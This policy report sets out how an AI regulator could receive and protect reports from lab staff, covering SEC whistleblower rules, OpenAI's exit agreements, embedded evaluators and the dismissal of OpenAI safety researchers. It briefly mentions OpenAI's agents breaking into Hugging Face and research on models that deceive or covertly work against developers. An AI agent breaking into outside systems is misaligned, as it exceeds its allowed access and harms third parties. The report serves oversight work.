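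A regulator could pay staff who report serious violations a percentage of the resulting fines, and cover costs for everyone else who reports. The costs would include independent legal advice and, for someone who loses her job after an honest report, perhaps a year's salary. The regulator should pay these costs even if the concern turns out to be wrong, as long as the person had reasonable grounds. Otherwise an engineer who sees a 30% chance that a safety test failed would be wise to say nothing, even though the regulator would want to know. The SEC pays its awards from a fund of money collected through sanctions, and the fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. A new AI regulator would have collected few fines, so it would need a levy on the labs or public money to start with.

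### Giving advice before a report

Many people with a concern don't know whether it is serious, whether they may disclose it, or what will happen to them if they do. The SEC runs a hotline for such questions and usually returns calls within three business days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Its staff returned 2,500 calls in fiscal 2022. An AI regulator should offer the same kind of hotline, with faster callbacks for anyone who says a launch is days away.

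An official who hears about a grave danger can't ignore it, even if the employee called only for advice. Some employees will therefore want to talk first to someone who has no duty to act. The regulator can fund independent lawyers for this, paired with a technical adviser who can tell an engineer that her worry is a known problem with a known fix, or that it is worse than she thinks. Both would need to promise confidentiality, and neither should report to the regulator or take money from a lab.

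The SEC's rule that anonymous claimants must have a lawyer would be a serious obstacle at an AI line. Whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of the award, and Platt reports that lawyers and other intermediaries receive as much as 25% of what the programme pays out. A lawyer paid this way has no financial reason to take a case about a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no award to share. Anonymous reporting has to be possible without a lawyer, as it already is through the EU AI Office's online tool.

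### Sorting the reports

The first people to read reports need enough technical knowledge to understand them. If an engineer writes that her team picked the best of ten runs, a reader with no technical training may not see the problem. At least one person on each shift should be able to follow a test log and know what to ask for next. The first readers also need access to the lab's earlier filings, since a report is often interesting only when compared with the company's own account.

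The workload depends mostly on the number of serious reports. Suppose, for example, that a line gets 300 reports a year. Staff can dismiss 200 of them in 20 minutes each, which takes about 67 hours. Another 70 need half a day each, or 280 hours. The last 30 each need two specialists for three days, or 1,440 hours. The total is about 1,790 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, and the 30 serious reports account for four-fifths of it. Doubling the number of dismissible reports would add less than two weeks of work, while ten more serious reports would add twelve. A regulator that cuts its specialists to save money would therefore lose the staff it needs for most of the work.

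The regulator's staff should sort reports by how soon harm could happen, then by how strong the evidence is. A vague report about a model due for release in days may deserve a phone call before a well-documented one about last year's paperwork. Staff should also record which official's decision each report affects and check that the report reached that official, since some people at the FAA knew things about the 737 MAX that the agency's training group didn't.

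It can be hard to tell whether an anonymous reporter works at the lab. The nonprofit AIWI, which campaigns for protections for AI employees, has this problem with an anonymous survey of lab staff. One of its solutions is to ask about trivial details that only someone inside the company would know. A regulator could do the same, using details that hundreds of employees know, such as the name of an internal tool.

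### Replying to someone without a name

An SEC whistleblower can wait years for news. Platt cites a 2022 Bloomberg investigation with a headline about Wall Street whistleblowers who tip off the SEC but "hear nothing back". One reason for this silence is that a reply could reveal an investigation to someone who might talk. But an engineer who hears nothing will probably conclude that nobody read her report, and may tell her colleagues so.

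The EU's Whistleblower Directive normally requires an authority, at a minimum, to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Three months is too slow for AI because a lab can release several models in that time. A better routine would be to acknowledge the report within a day, ask a first technical question within a week, and say in every message when the next one will come. The reporter then doesn't have to check the inbox every night.

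Follow-up questions can reveal who wrote a report. If anyone at the lab sees the question "Were you in the meeting on 3 March?", they can narrow the author down to six people. The regulator would learn more, without exposing anyone, by asking "What would we find in the log for that test?" The regulator's staff should request only documents that many people can open. They should also warn the author that files can carry hidden marks showing who downloaded them, and tell her never to use a work device.

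The regulator can usually tell the staff member something about the result without revealing details of its inquiry. For example, it could say, "We checked the version you mentioned against the company's records. They differ, and we are following this up." If the check found nothing, the regulator should explain what it looked at, because the staff member may see that it looked in the wrong place.

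### Asking staff whether they know and trust the line

Earlier surveys suggest that AI staff fear retaliation, but a regulator also needs to know whether they could name a place to report concerns and would expect an answer. A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University covers this more directly. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know. AIWI says it will publish a report but will not compare companies. This may encourage employees to take part, but a regulator won't be able to tell from the report which lab has the problem.

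A reporting line can easily lose people if its privacy promises appear to conflict. AIWI advertises that it collects no metadata, then explains elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. There may be a harmless technical distinction between the two, but AI engineers will notice the discrepancy, and some will leave the site.

A regulator could run its own annual survey of a random sample of staff at every lab and report the response rate. The survey should test what staff know instead of asking whether they feel informed. For example, it could ask, "Where outside the company could you report a safety concern, and would you have to give your name?" If only one engineer in five answers correctly, the regulator can infer very little about the lab from a year with few or no reports.

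## Removing agreements and company rules that silence staff

An engineer can know where to report a concern but believe that she isn't allowed to. She signed a contract when she joined the lab, has accepted several policies since, and may have to sign another agreement when she leaves. Most of these documents require her to keep company information confidential. Without a lawyer, she can't easily tell which of those promises a court would enforce, and if she guesses wrong, she could lose her job or her shares.

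### How ordinary clauses stop a report

Non-disclosure agreements are the most common obstacle. Every lab needs them to stop employees from taking its training methods to a competitor. But if an agreement defines "confidential information" as everything an employee learns at work and makes no exception for public authorities, it also bars her from telling a regulator that the lab botched a test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

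A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. An employee can hardly report a danger without criticising whoever let it arise. Some companies have extended such clauses to what employees tell regulators. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement* (2024) quotes one that restricted any communication with the SEC that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company.

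Labs pay much of their staff's income in equity (shares or similar stakes), which normally "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. If the company can cancel vested equity, an engineer with $2 million of it could lose it all by speaking up.

Some agreements let employees talk to an authority only if they notify the company first. This removes most of the value of a confidential report, since the company learns who is reporting before the regulator does.

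Many employee handbooks also tell staff to refer any outside contact to the legal department. This is usually meant to stop engineers from answering on the company's behalf, which is reasonable. But a rule that "all communication with regulators goes through Legal" also forbids them to use a reporting line, even if nobody intended that.

### Rule 21F-17

Since August 2011, the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) has barred anyone from acting to "impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a suspected breach of securities law. The rule's text in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, as an example. It makes an exception for certain information connected with the legal representation of a client, so a company can still stop its lawyers from passing on what it told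 them in confidence.

Part (b) covers the SEC's own lawyers. US professional ethics rules generally bar a lawyer from discussing a case with certain employees of a company that has its own lawyer, unless that lawyer agrees. Many SEC investigators are lawyers, so without an exception they might have to ask the company's counsel for permission to call a whistleblower back. Part (b) lets them talk directly to a director, officer, agent or employee who has "initiated communication" with the SEC about a possible violation.

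The exception doesn't cover an employee whom the SEC approaches first. An AI regulator that wants to privately interview employees it picks should ask for a broader exception that lets its lawyers speak to any willing employee without the lab's consent.

According to Ceresney, June and Riewe's *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*, Rule 21F-17 covers private companies as well as listed ones. It therefore applies to AI labs, but it protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. An engineer can rely on it to tell the SEC that she believes her lab misled investors about a safety test, but she needs other protection to tell the EU AI Office that the test was too easy.

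### What the SEC has punished

| Company | Who signed | What the wording did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses in some internal investigations | Required the legal department's approval before they discussed the interview | $130,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | New employees, and about 400 departing ones | Barred disclosure to outsiders, and made leavers certify that they had not complained to any agency | $10 million |
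| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | At least 362 clients | Let them answer the SEC but not approach it | $18 million |
| Seven listed companies, September 2024 | Employees and consultants | Gave up whistleblower awards | $19,500 to $1,386,000 each |
| GQG Partners, September 2024 | 12 job candidates and a former employee | Required candidates to notify the firm of SEC requests, and the former employee to withdraw earlier statements | $500,000 |
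| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 departing employees | Gave up whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

KBR, an engineering firm, was the first company the SEC charged over the wording of a confidentiality agreement. When KBR investigated alleged misconduct, it had the employees it interviewed promise not to discuss the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", according to WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement*. Employees who broke the promise could lose their jobs. KBR had a respectable reason for the requirement, since witnesses who compare notes can spoil an investigation. It had also begun using the form long before the SEC's whistleblower interference rule existed.

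The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from coming forward. It still found a breach because the wording of KBR's confidentiality agreements might discourage people from doing so, according to the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). A regulator that had to prove that someone kept quiet would first need to find a person who had never contacted it. If the wording alone is enough, an official can establish the breach by reading the agreement.

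From 2011 to 2019, employment contracts at the investment firm D. E. Shaw treated anything learned at work as confidential if disclosing it could be expected to harm the firm. That would nearly always include evidence of wrongdoing. Some departing employees would also lose deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, unless they declared that they had not "made, filed or lodged any complaints" with any government agency. Someone who had already made a confidential report could sign a false statement, or refuse to sign and reveal that she had reported.

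In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed the whole firm to explain that no agreement stopped anyone from talking to regulators, and it put similar language in its policies. But it left the employment contract unchanged for two more years and the leaving declaration until 2023, after the SEC had started investigating. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) mentions one former employee whom the documents had at first discouraged from contacting the agency. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably reread her contract rather than an email from six years ago. The fine was more than twenty times the previous record under this rule, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement*.

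In the J.P. Morgan case, clients who accepted more than $1,000 to settle a dispute typically had to keep everything about their account confidential. They could respond to "any inquiry" from the SEC but could not contact it on their own. Such an agreement at an AI lab would let an engineer answer questions in a private interview but prevent her from reporting a danger that the regulator did not know about.

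J.P. Morgan had reported some of these disputes to the brokerage industry's own regulator. The SEC (2024) held that this did not "in any way mitigate" the restriction on clients. A lab might similarly argue that its staff don't need to contact a regulator because its coordinators already report incidents. By the SEC's reasoning, a company's report does not replace hearing from the person concerned.

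In September 2024, the SEC penalized companies for agreements that had exceptions for whistleblowers but weakened them with other clauses. The SEC (2024) found that GQG's settlement allowed a former employee to report possible violations but required the person to affirm that they had not done so and knew of nothing worth investigating. At seven other companies, staff could talk to the SEC but had to give up any whistleblower award. Two of those companies also let consultants disclose information only when the law required it and after telling the company, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Reaches Three Separate Resolutions In Continued Focus On Whistleblowers*.

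Foot Locker's agreements likewise let people take part in an SEC investigation while "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits". The company had started to remove the clause before the SEC contacted it, but it missed some templates, and departing staff kept signing the old wording for about three more months, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026). The penalty came to $1,000 per agreement, as Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes.

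By the same measure, J.P. Morgan paid about $50,000 per client. D. E. Shaw paid about $25,000 per leaving declaration, though that fine also covered its employment contracts. A fine of $1,000 per agreement would barely affect the finances of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still produce a public order that names the company and describes its wording, and lawyers at other companies check their own contracts against such orders. An AI regulator that wants the fine itself to hurt should set it in proportion to what the clause threatened to take from staff.

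### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement or broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024). Because of the secrecy, departing staff could not learn about the agreement from former colleagues, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not allowed to make them.

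Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the day after the report that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

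Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on whether the leadership had known so little. One termination letter told departing employees they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, had signed the letter, and the chief operating officer had signed the non-disparagement agreement, according to the Vox report quoted by mhlakhani (2024). Altman's signature was on other company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the leak suggested that he did know. That is possible, but chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

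OpenAI then backed down and wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI never cancelled any vested equity, but the threat could silence former employees without being carried out. If someone said nothing for three years because of the clause, the company's records would not show this, and OpenAI could still truthfully report that it had never enforced the clause.

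In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employee agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process.

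Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the federal AI whistleblower bill, followed up on 1 August by asking OpenAI how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received from employees since 2023, and whether it had allowed each one (Grassley, 2024). Any regulator could ask a lab the same questions. A high number would show that staff believe they need permission. Zero would be harder to interpret, because employees who are afraid to report a concern will also be afraid to ask for permission.

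Nearly two years after the complaint, no outcome is publicly known. The Foot Locker order of May 2026 was the first under Rule 21F-17 since Paul Atkins became SEC chairman in April 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so the agency brought no such case against OpenAI in his first year. By contrast, press coverage and the embarrassment that followed got former employees out of their agreements within about a week.

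### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on 4 June 2024. Eleven, including Kokotajlo, were from OpenAI, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

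They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
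3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. But a company-run hotline does not meet the second principle, because it does not reach regulators or anyone else outside the company.

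The fourth principle drew the most serious objections. Confidential information about a dangerous ability may help someone reproduce that ability, and nobody can take the information back once it is public. It is also unclear who decides that the other processes have failed. An engineer may think the process failed even though the board examined the concern and rejected it. The letter's signatories partly met these objections by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

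Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later publish what they heard. This seems plausible, and the people most likely to notice a danger would then know less. The argument is much weaker against confidential contact with a regulator, which keeps the information away from competitors and newspapers, though some colleagues might still become more guarded around safety staff.

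### What companies and governments have adopted

| Principle | What labs have done | What governments have added |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging of criticism over risks | OpenAI dropped its standard clause, and Anthropic promised to exempt safety concerns | California bars contracts that block protected disclosures |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Internal hotlines | California requires a route to directors, and the EU AI Office has its own tool |
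| Open criticism | Code of Practice signatories promise a "healthy risk culture" | Little that is specific to AI |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | Apparently no lab has promised this | The EU protects some public disclosures about breaches of law |

Anthropic also had to correct its contracts. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some had not made clear whether people could mention them. He said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic wrote into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The right to disclose the clause matters because OpenAI's agreements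 had stayed hidden for years, partly because their own terms kept them secret.

The EU Whistleblower Directive comes closest to the fourth principle. It can protect someone who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But here too, the Directive covers only breaches of law and work relationships under EU law.

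The labs' published reporting policies differ mainly in scope. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises that employees may go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month let staff anonymously report possible breaches of that policy to the executive responsible for it, and required a way to take the report to the board if it was about that executive. That provision is closely tied to safety, but it might not cover a danger that the policy had failed to foresee. Google's public code of conduct provides a helpline and bans retaliation. These apply to misconduct of every kind, and an engineer might be unsure whether a doubtful test result counts as misconduct.

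A regulator comparing such policies should look most closely at how they treat outside contact. Even an excellent internal hotline doesn't help an engineer whose employment contract still requires permission before she talks to an authority. The regulator should therefore ask each lab for its handbook, training slides, and templates for employment, equity, consulting, settlement and separation agreements. It should also ask for a random sample of signed agreements with names removed, because Foot Locker's old wording survived in templates that somebody forgot to update.

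### A drafting test for contracts and policies

A lab can keep its coordinators and still leave staff free to make contact themselves, if it separates speaking for the company from speaking for oneself. D. E. Shaw's revised contract of 2019 is a reasonable starting point. It lets employees give confidential information, including documents, to any regulator "without disclosure to the D. E. Shaw Group". But the exception covers only "possible violations of law or regulation", so an AI lab that copied it would still silence an engineer who saw a lawful danger. A better clause might read:

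> The regulatory affairs team answers public authorities on the company's behalf, so any request you receive for the company's position should go to that team. You may also speak for yourself to any public authority, whether or not it contacted you first, about anything you have learned at work that bears on safety or the law. You may give it documents. You do not need permission, and you do not have to tell us before or afterwards. This will not affect your pay, your equity or any award.

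The lab can reasonably require staff to send model weights, passwords and instructions for making weapons only through a secure channel that the authority has set up. It can also reasonably require them to withhold confidential legal advice, but they can still describe the underlying facts, even if they have discussed them with a company lawyer.

To test a set of documents, imagine an engineer who wants to report tonight that her team tested the wrong version of a model. She has to be able to answer yes to every question below after reading everything she has signed:

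| Can she… | Wording that fails |
|---|---|
| contact the regulator before it contacts her? | "You may respond to official inquiries" |
| do so without telling anyone at the lab? | "Notify Legal before any disclosure" |
| send the test log? | "Company documents may not leave company systems", with no exception |
| report a danger that breaks no law? | "You may report suspected violations of law" |
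| keep her vested equity and any award? | "You waive any monetary recovery" |
| leave the company without revealing that she reported? | "You confirm that you have filed no complaint" |

If a clause fails, the lab should rewrite the clause itself, since a general exception elsewhere in the contract did not protect GQG. It should then write to everyone who signed the old version, including contractors and former staff. D. E. Shaw sent letters only to former employees who had joined the firm or signed the leaving declaration since its 2017 email. The lab's letter should quote the old wording and state that it no longer applies, so that anyone who still has the contract can tell which sentence to disregard.

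## Placing outside evaluators inside a lab

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let embedded evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators can get closer to staff than current AI laws let a regulator get. But the lab negotiates the terms, which determine which employees the evaluators meet and how much of what they hear they can publish. A well-drafted contract lets an engineer talk to any public authority, but it may not specify what she can say to an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that works inside labs with their permission.

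### What evaluators can learn from staff

In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published the most detailed guide to these arrangements, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). It lists five ways for evaluators to learn from staff: interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels.

An evaluator who works inside the lab can check an engineer's answer against the logs and return with more questions the next day. A questionnaire lets the evaluator ask everyone the same question and find out how many people doubt a test. In a demonstration, the evaluator watches an engineer run the test, much as a drug inspector watches an operator. The evaluator can also attend meetings and hear staff argue about a release before anyone writes up the decision.

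Internal messages, which staff write without an outsider in mind, may be the most useful of the five. If an engineer asked her team in March, "are we sure this is the right version?", an evaluator can find the message in August, even if the engineer has forgotten it and no coordinator would think to ask her about it.

Once staff know that an evaluator can read a channel, some will move awkward conversations to private messages or save them for lunch. People in a meeting may also choose their words more carefully if an outsider is taking notes. Evaluators can reduce this by attending meetings routinely, so that their presence doesn't mark a topic as sensitive. They should also ask for messages from before they arrived. If staff argued openly about tests until October and have hardly mentioned them since, evaluators should ask why.

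Hosting evaluators takes up staff time, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs appoint a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work. According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and the company answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Somebody had to find the right people to answer those questions. But a liaison is still a company coordinator. A liaison can reasonably book rooms and explain who ran which test, but evaluators who let the liaison choose whom they meet give up much of the benefit of being inside the lab.

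Charnock and colleagues also recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A lab that refused a request, such as one to meet a particular engineer, would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

### METR's access from February to November 2026

METR began working with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time in February. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the lab approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which did not need the labs' approval.

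The labs still kept considerable control. Each could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself, and METR explicitly mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims were redacted without a note. A lab could also withdraw, without anyone announcing it, until it approved its own material for publication.

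METR said that needing the labs' goodwill affected its reporting. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and a regulator can accept them without assuming that METR passed on every doubt it heard from staff.

METR also sent one employee to Anthropic in March for three weeks of testing, which a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated. In July and August, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. Their evaluators spent six days on site but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators presumably relied heavily on records and explanations from OpenAI's staff.

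Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said METR would publish the team's risk assessments. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, though it can approve sharing architecture when it matters to a risk. On everything else, it encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

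That instruction is more useful than a list of approved interviewees because an engineer who reads it knows she may answer a question at the coffee machine without first checking whether she is on a list. It doesn't guarantee privacy, since a manager could still ask her what she said.

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance. Anthropic has the final say on what falls into them. METR can state publicly what access it actually received.

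The formal rights don't predict how much a lab redacts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

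The subjects probably explain much of the difference. A critique of a risk report reveals little to competitors, but details of how a lab speeds up its research could be very valuable to them. However, METR's note on that assessment describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories Anthropic announced in October. A regulator should therefore read the terms printed on each report rather than assume that a general announcement applied.

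### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including discussions with the people responsible for the work.

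The table sets two of these agreements beside METR's earlier terms.

| Arrangement | How evaluators learn from staff | What the lab can keep out of the report | What evaluators can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four labs, from February | Each lab supplies information | Any of its own non-public information | METR notes redactions it considers highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic encourages staff to share, outside excluded categories | Information in fixed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | What access METR got, and whether it thinks a redaction was justified |
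| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI approves staff in advance | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | The published terms list models and documents, but no interviews | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

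As the labs and evaluators describe them, none of these arrangements includes a promise of private interviews like the one nuclear inspectors can rely on.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, has the most detailed published rules on talking to staff. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an engineer who isn't on the list can't raise a worry with Apollo without her employer finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

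Apollo also can't publish what it learns in a conversation with an employee unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped part of a test. Apollo can look for the gap in the test records. If it can't find it, it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the team skipped that part. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

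The rule is reasonable because an engineer may be wrong, and the NRC also wants a second source for what a single interviewee says. But the NRC's inspectors don't need the plant to be that source, whereas Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm statements that count against OpenAI. By requesting attestation, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what somebody said. If Apollo has spoken to only four approved people about that test, their managers may be able to guess who it was. The EU's competition procedure is better because it keeps both the employee's answer and the company's corrections.

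The earlier invented example, in which 5 of 40 people hold the same material concern, shows how much the two rules could matter. If the lab approved ten people at random and all of them spoke openly, the evaluators would hear the concern about 78% of the time. If the lab then confirmed half of what they heard, and they could establish nothing without its help, the concern would reach the published report about 39% of the time. If all five people were on one team and the lab left that team off the list, both figures would be zero. A regulator should therefore ask how a lab chose the staff it approved.

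Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although those were the models that worried staff in the November Axios report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

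METR's new agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities in searching one large training run for misbehaviour that the company missed. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz says this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny of what staff believe.

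Critics quoted by NPR wanted more contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so a regulator can check then whether access has improved.

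### What the White House accord and the evaluators' standard require

In late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments include partnering with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Koch et al., 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*), but a moral obligation carries no fine. As Anthropic and Koch et al. describe the evaluator commitment, a lab could honour it without letting an evaluator meet any of its engineers.

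OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he points out that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised two weeks before the signing. A regulator that measures a lab only against the accord will therefore probably conclude that the lab has done enough.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum working conditions for evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators do the same, a regulator can compare labs' terms. But documenting a restriction doesn't remove it, and an evaluator could complete the documentation accurately even if it interviewed nobody in six weeks.

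Anthropic's own, stricter standard is that evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access to assess the risks, and freedom to publish. Its arrangement with METR provides good access, at least on paper, but the November redactions show that freedom to publish has limits. Independence is harder to arrange because somebody has to pay the evaluators. Transluce takes no funding from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR and other nonprofits have discussed using their own funds for some of their work at Anthropic, while Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic says a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay, but neither arrangement exists yet.

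The published terms also give evaluators no regular route to a regulator. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Charnock and colleagues would, as a last resort, send particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body. That seems essential when the dispute is about whether the board itself is ignoring a danger.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

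According to Koch, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days after it signed the accord. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had published its report on the break-in in late August.

The three researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissals and their concerns about AI. On 9 October OpenAI responded on X that it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

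The researchers disputed this, and each gave a different account:

- Korbak said he was told that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said "talking to METR" was his job, and that nobody had given him any more details.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable enough to monitor. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.
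- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error at OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes.

In their letter, the three said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders were "outside the mandates of our jobs". Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

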